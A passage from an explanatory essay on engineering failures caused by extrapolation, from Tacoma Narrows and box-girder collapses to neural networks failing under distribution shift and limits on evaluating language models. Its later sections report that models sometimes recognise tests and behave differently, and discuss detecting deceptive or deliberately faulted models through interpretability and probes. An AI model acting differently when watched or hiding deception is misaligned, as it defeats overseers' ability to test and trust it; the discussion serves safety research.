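where J is the deck's rotational inertia, K its resistance to twisting and c its damping, the friction that drains energy from the motion. The term a is the push from the wind in the direction of movement, and it becomes stronger as the wind rises. While a is less than c, every twist dies away. Once a exceeds c, each twist is larger than the last. If each were 2% larger, the motion would double in 35 twists, or about three minutes at Tacoma's rate.

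Engineers call this self-excited motion torsional flutter, and aircraft designers had been dealing with it in wings and tails since the First World War. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, engineers still disagree about some details, including how the vortices helped to start the twisting. Unlike resonance, flutter begins at a threshold wind speed and gets worse as the wind rises. If a bridge has never twisted, its record doesn't show whether the winds so far have been far below that threshold or just under it.

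The deep trusses on older bridges had raised the threshold, because they resisted twisting and let air pass through. Designers, however, thought of them as protection against uneven traffic. When deflection theory showed that long bridges hardly needed them for that purpose, designers removed them, and with them a protection against wind that the theory did not cover. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's original plan told WSDOT that a bridge built to it would have survived the wind of that November. The plan called for 25-foot trusses, much deeper than the most advanced theory of the day required.

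In 1941 J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, listed more than a century of wind damage to suspension bridges and wrote that the problems "had simply been forgotten". Leading designers of the 1930s had blamed the old failures on heavy traffic and bad workmanship.

The success of the George Washington Bridge was not evidence that a deck less than a fifth as heavy would be safe, even though the new span was shorter. Relying on a theory that is correct but incomplete is also risky, because it can encourage builders to cut their safety margin, the extra strength or stiffness they keep to cover what they do not know. Making a girder twice as strong as the calculations require gives some protection against dangers that nobody has thought of, and trimming it to the calculated requirement removes that protection.

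Fox described the same trade in 1986. Before computers, engineers used large safety factors to cover whatever they could not analyse, and better analysis had since let them use smaller ones. He thought the newer bridges were just as safe because the margin was more uniform throughout the structure. This is reasonable if the program includes all the important loads, but at Tacoma a more exact calculation of the static loads would only have shown more precisely how thin a deck could carry them.

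### Wind tunnels

The federal board that investigated the collapse included Othmar Ammann, who had designed the George Washington Bridge, and the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán. In its conclusions, reprinted in Griggs (2022), the board found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind, and that stiffness against static forces did not guarantee stability against moving ones. It called for experiments on how wind acts on suspension bridges.

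Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington had begun such experiments before the collapse, using a 54-foot model. He suggested cutting holes in the girders or covering their flat sides with rounded shapes. The owners had ordered steel for the covers when the bridge fell. The board found the evidence inconclusive on whether streamlining would have affected the vertical waves, and saw some evidence that it could have made the twisting worse.

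A model can predict the behaviour of a bridge that nobody has built if engineers match certain ratios. For flutter the most important is

U / (nB),

where n is now the number of twists per second and B the width of the deck. It compares how far the wind travels during one twist with how wide the deck is. At Tacoma it was 62/(0.2 × 39), or about 7.9. A model a fiftieth of the size that twists twice a second reaches the same ratio in a wind of only 8 miles per hour. If its mass, shape and damping are also in proportion, engineers can turn up the fan until it flutters, work out the corresponding wind speed for the real bridge, and change the design before anyone builds it. Like the Wright brothers' small wings, the model yields predictions about untried conditions without a complete mathematical theory.

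The replacement bridge at Tacoma opened in 1950 with deep open trusses and gratings in the road that let air through. Wind-tunnel tests became routine for long bridges, and WSDOT reports that the US government requires them for federally funded bridges. Fox's firm tested most of its suspension and cable-stayed bridges because its mathematical models for wind were "very poor", and the results sometimes led it to change a deck's cross-section. Engineers still use deflection theory, but they now also check aerodynamic stability.

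Despite the collapse, the board declared that engineers already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, and that further research would mainly make bridges cheaper. Ammann was more cautious in his later comments. He wrote that structures of a new magnitude raise problems for which "neither theory nor practical experience furnish an adequate guide".

### Steel box girders

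In the 1960s engineers began to build many bridges as long hollow boxes of welded steel plate. These resist twisting well and use little material, so they avoid the weakness of the Tacoma deck. Their danger is that a thin plate buckles under compression. For a flat plate of thickness t and width b, the stress at which this happens is proportional to

(t/b)².

A plate half as thick but equally wide buckles at a quarter of the stress. A small dent or the stress left by welding makes little difference in a thick plate, because the steel would yield long before it buckled, but it can make a thin plate fail under a load it would otherwise carry. According to Brady, designers of the large box girders had neglected this effect.

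In November 1969 a box girder over the Danube in Vienna buckled during construction, but nobody was killed. In June 1970 part of the bridge at Milford Haven in Wales buckled while workers were extending it outwards from a pier. The Open University's *Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge failure*, which also covers later bridges, gives five deaths, though other accounts give four. In October 1970 workers at Melbourne's West Gate Bridge tried to correct the curvature of a span by weighing it down with concrete blocks, and the steel on top buckled. When workers removed bolts from a joint to flatten the buckle, the span fell and killed 35 people. Another box girder collapsed near Koblenz in Germany in November 1971, killing at least twelve.

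All these bridges failed before they opened to traffic. A partly built bridge can carry its load quite differently from a finished one, so the good record of completed box girders was weak evidence about how to build the next one.

The German engineer Joachim Scheer, who catalogued more than 400 bridge failures in the book *Failed Bridges*, judged that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any of them, because either the designers had never considered the effect that destroyed the bridge or somebody had been plainly reckless. Tacoma supports this view, and West Gate supports it even more strongly. Quebec is a partial exception, because the designers could have found their error by recalculating the weight, though they needed a correct calculation more than a detailed one.

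### Testing the thesis

Sibly and Walker chose their cases because the cases fitted a pattern. They showed that extrapolation, using a design outside the range in which people have tried it, can destroy a bridge, but they could not show how often this happens because nobody counted the designs that engineers extended safely. The George Washington Bridge, for example, almost doubled the record span and did not collapse. Floods have probably destroyed more bridges than any neglected structural effect.

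*Analysis of Structural Failures* (Blockley, 1977) assessed 23 major accidents and found that human error of one kind or another was the dominant reason. This overlaps with the explanation that designers forgot why old rules existed, since such forgetting is also a human error, but the two explanations suggest different remedies. Better supervision might have saved the workers at Quebec and West Gate, but at Tacoma the supervisors shared the designer's mistake.

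The best-known part of the study is also the least secure. The failures came in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and about 1970, at intervals of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If the three middle dates had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, the chance that no interval would be shorter than 28 years is

(1 − 4 × 28/123)³ = 0.0007,

or about 1 in 1,400. This looks impressive, but the calculation is valid only if someone drew up the list before looking at the dates. Anyone free to choose from 143 accidents can find many regular series, and adding the Wheeling collapse of 1854 would break this one. Sibly and Walker offered the interval only as a point for discussion. They suggested that 30 years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with what the previous one knew.

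In 1993 Petroski used the pattern to predict a major failure around 2000. He thought it would most likely involve a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers directly to the deck. Engineers had first intended the type for spans of up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000 feet. Cables were also vibrating unexpectedly, especially in rain. On one bridge over Dongting Lake in China, they swung by as much as 4 feet until engineers fitted dampers, which absorb the motion.

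No such bridge had collapsed by 2004, when Petroski reviewed the forecast. He pointed instead to two footbridges that had swayed alarmingly, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London in June 2000. Designers had allowed for the downward force of footsteps but not for the small sideways push people give as they shift from foot to foot. Someone who takes two steps a second pushes once to each side every second, which was close to the rate at which these bridges naturally swayed. As the deck began to move, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more. In later tests on one span of the Millennium Bridge, the movement stayed small until about 160 people were walking on it and then grew rapidly, a threshold much like the one for flutter.

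Before the Paris bridge opened, engineers tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat, but it still swayed on its first day. The Millennium Bridge closed after three days and reopened in February 2002 with dampers.

These footbridges are good evidence for the mechanism that Sibly and Walker described, because a familiar type of bridge had become light and slender enough for a neglected force to matter. The force was already known, since crowds had made road bridges sway in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987. But the footbridges are poor evidence for Petroski's forecast, because a forecast is hard to get wrong if any swaying within a few years of the date can confirm it. He had expected a dramatic failure, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, but accepted two bridges of other types that swayed and did not fall.

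Petroski moved his predicted date for the next collapse to about 2030 and, in his article for AISC, still considered cable-stayed bridges a likely candidate. A cable-stayed bridge in Genoa did collapse in 2018, killing 43 people, but it was 51 years old and its steel had corroded. An engineer can take the general warning seriously and look for effects that grow as a design becomes longer or lighter without believing that collapses follow a schedule.

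### Did one in four American bridges fall?

Writers on engineering often repeat that a quarter of American iron bridges failed in the nineteenth century. A slide by the computer scientist David Patterson, on the USENIX website, applies the figure to "iron truss railroad bridges". The earliest version found for this report is a footnote in David McCullough's *The Great Bridge* (1972), which the blog post *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870’s* (2020) reproduces. McCullough wrote that about forty bridges a year fell in the 1870s, "or about one out of every four built". He meant bridges of all kinds and added that road bridges failed most often, so the slide's claim is narrower than his.

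The figure of forty collapses a year comes from the engineer George Vose, who gave it as a minimum in *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887). He gave no total to compare it with, and McCullough is the earliest traceable source for the "one in four".

The one-in-four figure is also hard to believe, because forty collapses a year would be a quarter of the bridges built only if Americans built 160 a year. Railways added about 40,000 miles of line in the 1870s, and even one bridge every ten miles would make 400 a year, before counting any on roads. A true failure rate would also compare the forty collapses with all the bridges then standing, most of which were built in earlier years. If there were 20,000 (an invented number), one in 500 fell each year.

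Vose's cases also differ from those of Sibly and Walker in that few of the bridges were pioneering designs. Many came from companies that sold cheap, weak structures to local officials, and Vose thought five minutes of honest arithmetic would have been enough to condemn them. The theory was adequate, but buyers ignored it because the bridges were standing. Several railways had likewise adopted the Rider company's iron bridges despite published criticism, until one collapsed on the New York and Erie line in July 1850, according to Griggs (2019).

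The worst American case combined poor calculation with a change of material. Amasa Stone, a railway president, had built many successful wooden bridges using a design called the Howe truss. In 1865 he had one built entirely of iron at Ashtabula, Ohio, as STRUCTURE magazine recounts. It carried trains for eleven years before it collapsed in December 1876, killing more than 80 people. Investigators for the state legislature found that parts of it could bear only 1.2 to 1.6 times the ordinary load, even without allowing for the jolting of a moving train, and that it could have fallen at any time in the previous ten years. If ten trains a day had used the bridge, trains would have crossed it safely about 40,000 times. By the 3/n rule, even that record is consistent with a chance of collapse as high as 24% in the following year.

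Officials often tried to reassure the public by loading a new bridge and watching it stand. Vose objected that every bridge that fell had passed the same test every day before it fell. In one case, county commissioners accepted a bridge after a load test. Less than ten years later, it collapsed under a team of horses and a little snow, which together weighed no more than half the test load.

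## Learned systems outside the conditions they were tested in

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to steer by having it observe a person driving. The network usually kept to the road, but at one bridge it swerved so sharply that the person on board had to take the wheel. Pomerleau traced the swerve to particular weights in the network, an explanation that a count of miles driven could not have provided.

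### A network that steered by the grass

The network was tiny by present standards. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes a program that shrank each camera image to a grid of 30 by 32 pixels. These fed four intermediate units, which fed 30 output units, one for each steering direction, for a total of 3,960 connections. The network could learn a road in under five minutes, and for the highway tests it trained on about two miles of road.

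Grass bordered the left side of that stretch. In the camera image it formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner, which grew as the vehicle drifted left, so its size was a good indication of how far to turn right. Pomerleau drew the network's weights as a grid of light and dark squares and saw that the large ones lay in the upper corners. The middle and bottom of the image had little effect on the steering. On the bridge, a concrete barrier replaced the grass, and the network no longer had this cue. In a test on 180 new images, its average steering error more than doubled on the 32 that showed a guardrail on the left. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, Pomerleau later recalled finding the cause by testing the network's responses to many images. The thesis includes evidence from both the weights and the tests.

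The network had driven only about four miles when it reached the bridge. By the 3/n rule, four miles without a failure are consistent with any failure rate up to 0.75 per mile, so the record gave little assurance, though it also gave no warning. A longer record from the same sort of road could have been more misleading. After 1,000 miles without a failure, the upper bound would have been one failure in 333 miles. If none of those miles had included a bridge, they would not have been representative, and the network would still have swerved at the first one.

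Knowing the cause helped Pomerleau choose a repair. A common remedy at the time was to add random speckle to the training images so that a network could not rely on accidental details. Pomerleau tried it and the steering got worse, because the speckle hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible. He then had the program add false objects or recolour real ones in three quarters of the training images, mostly near the upper corners, where guardrails and passing cars appear. The retrained network gave the corners little weight and mainly followed the line at the left edge of the lane. It steered about as well with guardrails as without them. Its best run covered 21.2 miles, including the same bridge, and ended when the road changed width.

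The distances alone are poor evidence that the repair worked. If both networks had the same constant failure rate, there would still be a 16% chance, or 1/(1 + 5.3), that the second would last at least 5.3 times as long as the first. The 21.2 miles was also the second network's best run. The guardrail images and the changed weights are much stronger evidence.

Pomerleau also thought that more training miles probably would not have fixed the fault. Training reduces the total error over all the images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relying on grass removes one unit of error on each of 990 ordinary images and adds 50 units on each of ten bridge images. Total error falls by 490 units, so the network keeps relying on grass. Engineers could make large errors count for more, but the network would then also learn the human driver's occasional mistakes, and it would still learn nothing about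 situations that never came up in training.

### Equal test scores, unequal robustness

The grass was a real help on the training road. A harder problem arises when several cues work equally well there and training settles on one of them more or less by accident. Suppose a network estimates the right steering angle from the lane markings, m, and from the grass, g, and combines the two:

s = a·m + (1 − a)·g.

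If both cues give the same angle everywhere on the training road, every value of a gives the same steering, so no test on that road can distinguish one value from another. If the grass estimate is then wrong by 20 degrees at a bridge, a network with a = 0.9 errs by 2 degrees and one with a = 0.1 errs by 18. The value of a may depend only on the random initial weights.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained the same image-recognition network, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random start. They then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, on badly degraded copies, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

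| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Researchers already knew that accuracy falls on degraded images. The new finding was how much it varied between copies of the same network. The spread in accuracy was 24 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and the small differences in ordinary scores did not predict which copies would do well. On ObjectNet, overall accuracy hardly varied, but any two copies disagreed on about half the images, compared with a quarter of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. A larger network first trained on far more data was more accurate on every test, but its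 copies also diverged, most of all on images with altered contrast.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical system, a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They repeated the last stage of its training ten times from different random starts. The ten versions varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, so some extra variation was bound to occur by chance, but a statistical test suggested that chance alone would rarely produce so much (p = 0.007). For two of the versions, the researchers also compared the predicted risk of disease with its actual frequency. The results for the two were almost identical on the four familiar cameras but quite different on the new one.

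A network's past record may not hold after retraining, because retraining can introduce a new weakness even when the data, the program and the test score stay the same. Every car in a driverless fleet then shares the result of the random variation in that one training run.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulation to show that variation between training runs increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model is better than another. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates that models with the same average accuracy can make very different predictions. In its example, two versions of a language model are each 60% accurate but share only 20% of their predictions. This is best read as an extreme case, because two models that are each right on 60% of the questions must both be right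 on at least 20% of them.

In November 2026, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* reported a test on small language models from the public Pythia family. Each size came in ten versions that differed only in the random start of their original training. The researchers taught the models facts about invented people, cities and countries. They then asked questions that required combining two facts about a person, using people for whom the models had learned the facts only separately. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 in the smaller size and from 0.30 to 0.54 in the larger. The random start therefore also matters in language models, though the result would fully match that of the 50 image networks only if the ten versions scored equally on an ordinary test.

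The researchers then trained the worst of the smaller models to imitate the activity in one internal layer of a good one. Its score rose to 0.403, compared with 0.256 for a control procedure at the same layer. All four treated runs beat all four controls, which would happen by chance one time in 70. The researchers had found at least part of the difference inside the network and used what they found to reduce it.

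Some remedies require no such knowledge. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that equally good medical models often contradict each other about individual patients. It also found that developers can improve accuracy and stability by combining several models and accepting only the predictions on which they agree, though a doctor then has to assess the remaining patients. Larger models contradicted each other less.

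Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argued much more broadly from failures in unfamiliar conditions that learned systems lack the human ability to fill in missing information from context. Drivers do this when snow covers part of a lane line, and engineers cannot collect examples of every such gap. Waymo's crash record has since shown that learned systems can drive in ordinary city traffic, which had been in doubt. But filling gaps one at a time is still difficult, as the repeated entries into closed freeway lanes show.

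### Accuracy on the line

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. But there is also good evidence that its effect is often surprisingly regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to much older statistical methods. They measured each model's accuracy on new examples from its training conditions and on examples from changed conditions. Accuracy was usually lower under the changed conditions, but when they plotted the two scores against each other, the models lay close to a line.

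The line is straight only after a change of scale. Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

In an invented example, one model scores 84.1% in the old conditions and 69.1% in the new, and a second scores 97.7% and 93.3%. On the transformed scale, the first model's scores are 1 and 0.5 and the second's are 2 and 1.5, so the line through them has slope β = 1 and intercept α = −0.5. If a third model scores 93.3% in the old conditions, which is 1.5 on the transformed scale, the line predicts 1.0 in the new ones, or 84.1%. This prediction doesn't require knowing how any of the three models works.

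The fit was often very close. For 162 models that classified satellite images, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on images taken several years later, from the region where each model did worst. For over 1,000 models tested on a new collection of everyday photographs, it accounted for 99.5%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The fit was looser for photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, at 88% for models first trained on other photographs and 54% for models that were not.

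This strongly supports relying on statistics, because it means that a developer who improves a system in familiar conditions will usually improve it in unfamiliar ones too. But somebody must already have tested several models in the new conditions to draw the line, so a car company with no results from snow can't draw one for snow.

Comparing models with each other can reduce that requirement. If several networks label the same new images, they tend to agree more where they are more accurate, so a tester can estimate their accuracy without knowing the right answers. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), ranking by agreement closely matched ranking by actual accuracy on two collections of changed images, with correlations of 0.979 and 0.926. The tester still needs images from the new conditions, and the method can fail if the networks share a mistake, as the students' missile programs did.

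The results of Miller and of D'Amour are compatible. Miller and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracy varied widely, and those differences explained most of the variation in accuracy under new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues held ordinary accuracy almost constant, so they measured the scatter around the line relating the two accuracies. The scatter in total accuracy was small on ObjectNet and large on pixelated images. Such a line can therefore be excellent for judging whether a generation of models is improving, but poor for choosing which of two equally accurate models to install.

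### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found the clearest exception themselves when they trained models to recognise breast cancer in images of tissue from several hospitals. They then tested the models on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data and whose staff stained and photographed tissue differently. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. Altering the training images more aggressively reduced it considerably but did not eliminate it.

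In other cases the line slopes downward, so models that score better in the old conditions score worse in the new ones. Teney, Oh and colleagues found this in several real-world datasets, and argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) that earlier researchers could have missed it because of the models they chose to compare. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes one way to produce it. The researchers coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour gave a slight clue to the digit, and mislabelled some of the images. The usual line appeared when few labels were wrong, but it reversed when many were. In a similar experiment on satellite images, the line kept its usual slope if the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted all the wrong labels. A developer who knows about this mechanism can look for it before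 deployment by checking the labels and considering what clues the models might be using.

An average over a whole test set can also hide the opposite trend in a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained about 1,800 models to say whether a chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, and tested them on more than 71,000 images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. Overall, models that did better on images from the original hospitals also tended to do better on the new images, with a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 of the new images, 77% of the total, those models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.60.

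A trend can reverse on three quarters of the images and still hold in the total if the gain on the rest is large enough. Suppose a developer replaces model A with model B, which is more accurate at the old hospitals. At the new hospitals, accuracy falls from 80% to 78% on 77% of patients and rises from 60% to 80% on the other 23%. Average accuracy rises from 75.4% to 78.5%, although B is slightly less accurate on the group that includes most patients.

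Salaudeen and colleagues used a computer to search for images on which models with better overall scores did worse. A search through so many images will find some pattern, so they chose the images with one set of models and checked the correlation on others. Random subsets of the same size showed the usual positive correlation, and the hardest images showed almost none. The groups also made some medical sense, since the better-scoring models did worse on patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs. In a collection of sketches and paintings, by contrast, the search found a reversal in only a small fraction of the images.

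In an earlier version of their abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation is "often" a product of averaging. In the published version, they wrote more cautiously that it "can be". In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes a co-author as saying that the best model in one setting could be the worst for between 6% and 75% of the data in another.

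So a hospital installing such a program should test it on its own patients and examine the results group by group, but it still has to decide which groups. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked how well the unfamiliar-data tests that researchers use for question-answering systems reveal shortcuts those systems are known to take, and found that some tests reveal them far better than others. A tester who suspects a shortcut can choose a test that exposes it, as Pomerleau could once he suspected the grass.

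### Does the case from cars extend to language models?

A driverless taxi has one task, and its worst failures are crashes that police and insurers record. People use a general-purpose language model to draft contracts, repair software and ask about medical symptoms, and they keep finding new uses. Nobody can predict how common each use will be next year, so testers have no fixed set of representative conditions to sample.

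Rewording a question can be a change of conditions for a language model. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' scores on standard questions with how consistently they answered the same questions reworded. Among models with up to 15 billion weights, those with higher scores were less consistent (a correlation of −0.51), but among larger models they were more consistent (+0.79). Enlarging a system can therefore remove a weakness as well as create one, and someone who had studied only the small models would have been too pessimistic about the large ones.

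The volume of use ought to help, since a popular model can complete 100 million conversations very quickly. If nobody reports a serious harm in that time, and people report every such harm, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of one in 33 million. But a person who follows bad medical advice may never connect it with what happened later. If people report a fraction d of the harms, the bound becomes

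3 / (d × n),

and when d is one in 1,000 it rises to one in 33,000. The same silence would then be consistent with 3,000 serious harms. To estimate d, somebody has to examine a random sample of conversations and find out what followed. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it than they do in ordinary use.

Developers also replace their models often, and some of the losses people fear are too large to learn from. Suppose a company releases a new model every three months for ten years and none of the 40 causes a catastrophe. If each release counts as one trial, that record is still consistent with a risk of about 7% that the next one will. Aviation regulators face the same difficulty with new types of airliner, but a crash mostly harms the people on board, and regulators can then ground the other aircraft of that type.

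A firm can still rely on a record when it uses a language model for a narrow task. If it keeps to one version, gives the model only invoices to sort, and has staff check a random sample every week, it can calculate a failure rate as well as any fleet operator can. The record becomes weaker evidence as the tasks become more open-ended and the model gains the power to act without someone checking the result. A developer can restrict what the model may do, as Waymo does by keeping its cars off freeways, but this makes a general-purpose model less useful.

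### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun thinks ordinary engineering will deal with these dangers. In May 2024, replying to a call for urgent work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, he compared it to a demand in 1925 for a way to make airliners safe at near the speed of sound. He argued that engineers could hardly have made long-distance jets safe before anyone had invented the turbojet, and that they later did so through decades of careful design and refinement, without any special safety method. LeCun added that nobody yet had a design for a machine as clever as a cat, let alone one cleverer than people.

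The history supports LeCun on refinement, but a good deal of that refinement involved explaining failures. Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in flight within three months of each other in 1954. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal tore from fatigue. They could then tell designers of other aircraft what to avoid. The crashes were visible, the authorities could ground the fleet, and the losses, though terrible, were limited.

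Driverless cars meet those conditions fairly well, since operators can recall them and study each crash. Language models meet them for mistakes that users notice and can correct. Refinement can't fix a harm that nobody notices or a loss from which society could not recover. LeCun's answer depends on such systems being far away or arriving gradually, and AI has advanced quickly enough since 2024 that "far away" is a weak assumption. LeCun has since left Meta to build a different kind of system, which would plan its actions within limits that designers set.

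### What interpretability can deliver

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that developers "grow" their models more than they build them, and so cannot predict or rule out behaviour such as deception by testing alone. He also pointed out that the lack of explanations keeps models out of some uses where mistakes have serious consequences or the law requires reasons. He wants something like a medical scan that would examine a finished model for dangerous tendencies before release, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

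As evidence, Amodei cited an exercise in which one group at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden fault and other teams tried to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. The exercise shows that access to the inside of a model can help investigators find a fault, but we can't estimate from it how often they would miss one, because all the teams knew there was something to find.

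Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) that current tools leave part of a network's computation unexplained, so a researcher who sees no sign of deception cannot tell whether it is absent or the tool missed it. Nanda did not think behavioural testing would be highly reliable either, and recommended using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. Pomerleau's network is a small example of the problem. Inspecting the weights revealed that it depended on grass, and the repair removed that dependence, but the network still failed when the road changed width.

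Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further the same month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that the behaviour of large networks, like that of the weather or a brain, cannot be reduced to a short list of mechanisms, and that an explanation brief enough for a person to follow would leave out nearly everything in a terabyte-sized model. They also considered the field's results meagre after more than a decade of work. They would rather start from patterns of activity across the whole network and find out which ones accompany lying or harmful intentions, without explaining each connection.

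This is a strong argument against a complete account of a network, but engineers seldom need one. Knowing that Pomerleau's network relied on the upper corners of the picture was enough to predict where it would fail, even though Pomerleau had not explained all 3,960 connections. In another experiment, Pomerleau trained a network on a road with no left turns. A drawing of its weights revealed nothing obviously wrong, so Pomerleau showed the network roads at every position and angle and recorded how each intermediate unit affected the correct steering direction. On roads that curved left, the units suppressed the correct direction, so the analysis predicted the failure before any vehicle had met a left turn.

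That method worked because the network had only four intermediate units and two numbers, the position and angle of the road, covered the relevant situations. Pomerleau doubted that it would transfer easily even to speech recognition. No pair of numbers covers everything people might ask a language model.

Since 2025, researchers have moved towards more modest aims. Nanda's team had already found that a leading tool for splitting a network's activity into readable features was worse at recognising harmful requests than a much simpler probe, a small formula that detects one pattern of activity. In December 2025 the team announced that it would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and work instead on practical problems where it could measure progress. There is still a year left to meet Amodei's goal, but the largely qualitative findings that Simon and colleagues described are some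 way from a scan that could be used to clear a model for release.

In January 2026 János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work had informed the use of these simpler probes to detect misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Such a probe reads the network's internal state but does not explain how the network works, so it fits the approach of Hendrycks and Hiscott at least as well as Amodei's. The probes are also learned systems themselves. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes did well on short inputs but poorly on long ones, and had to redesign them before they were fit for use.

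## Whether understanding saves energy and data

The steam engine is a good test of whether theory saves fuel, because it was on LeCun's list of machines that came before their theories, and from early on engineers recorded how much coal it burned.

### Steam engines before and after Carnot

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam, then sprayed in cold water. This condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, so air pressure pushed the piston down. Engineers rated these engines by how many pounds of water a bushel of coal could raise by one foot. Around 1769 John Smeaton tested fifteen of them near Newcastle and found an average of about 5.6 million pounds. Burning a bushel releases roughly 900 million foot-pounds of heat, so the engines turned about 0.6% of that heat into work.

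Smeaton varied the parts of a small experimental engine one at a time and reached an efficiency of about 1%. While repairing a model Newcomen engine in the 1760s, James Watt measured its steam consumption and realised that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, which cold water had chilled on the previous stroke. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot, and his engines reached about 2.4%. Mining engineers in Cornwall then turned to higher-pressure steam and published monthly figures for one another's engines. Their best engine reached about 12% in a trial in 1835.

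None of these engineers had a theory of heat engines. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had published the beginnings of one in 1824, but few people read it for decades. Carnot argued that the work an engine can get from heat has a ceiling, which depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs. If some engine could beat an ideal reversible one, it could drive the reversible engine backwards, return all the heat to the boiler and still have work left over, which would be perpetual motion. In the form that Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson later gave it, the highest possible efficiency is

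1 − Tc/Th,

where Th is the temperature of the steam and Tc that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. Watt's engine took in steam at about 100 °C (373 kelvin). If its condenser was at 40 °C (313 kelvin), the ceiling was 1 − 313/373, or 16%, and the engine achieved about a seventh of that. Steam at 140 °C raises the ceiling to 24%, which explains why the Cornish engineers did well with high pressure.

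With Carnot's theory, designers could tell which changes were worth attempting. Hotter steam raises an engine's maximum possible efficiency, but replacing water with ether or alcohol does not. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel used the theory to design an engine that would burn its fuel at a very high temperature. He had to abandon much of the original plan, including an expected efficiency of about 73%, but his 1897 engine reached 26%, well above any steam engine of the time. The best steam power stations now reach about 47%, using steam at around 600 °C, for which the maximum possible efficiency is 65%.

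Efficiency therefore rose about twentyfold before engineers used thermodynamics and about fourfold afterwards. The later factor had to be smaller, because a twentyfold improvement on 12% would exceed 100%. But the early gains are weak evidence for trial and error alone, because Watt achieved his by using measurements to diagnose the problem, much as the Wright brothers did with their wind tunnel.

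### Between Volta and Maxwell

In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* (2026), Tomaso Poggio compared AI to electricity. He recalled that Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 gave scientists their first continuous source of current. Discoveries followed quickly, and engineers built motors and generators, but they had no full theory until James Clerk Maxwell published his equations in the 1860s. Poggio thinks AI is now somewhere between Volta and Maxwell. He also regrets waiting to apply machine learning to practical problems until he had a theoretical framework, which he had by 1990.

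Maxwell's theory led to some things that tinkering had not produced. It implied that electric and magnetic disturbances travel as waves at the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in the laboratory in the late 1880s, and radio followed within a decade. The theory also saved copper. Speech blurred on long telephone lines, and the obvious remedy was thicker copper wire. Oliver Heaviside used the theory to show that adding inductance, a kind of electrical inertia, would keep the signal clear, although the chief engineer of the British Post Office thought inductance did only harm. After 1900 telephone companies added coils to their lines and could use thinner wire.

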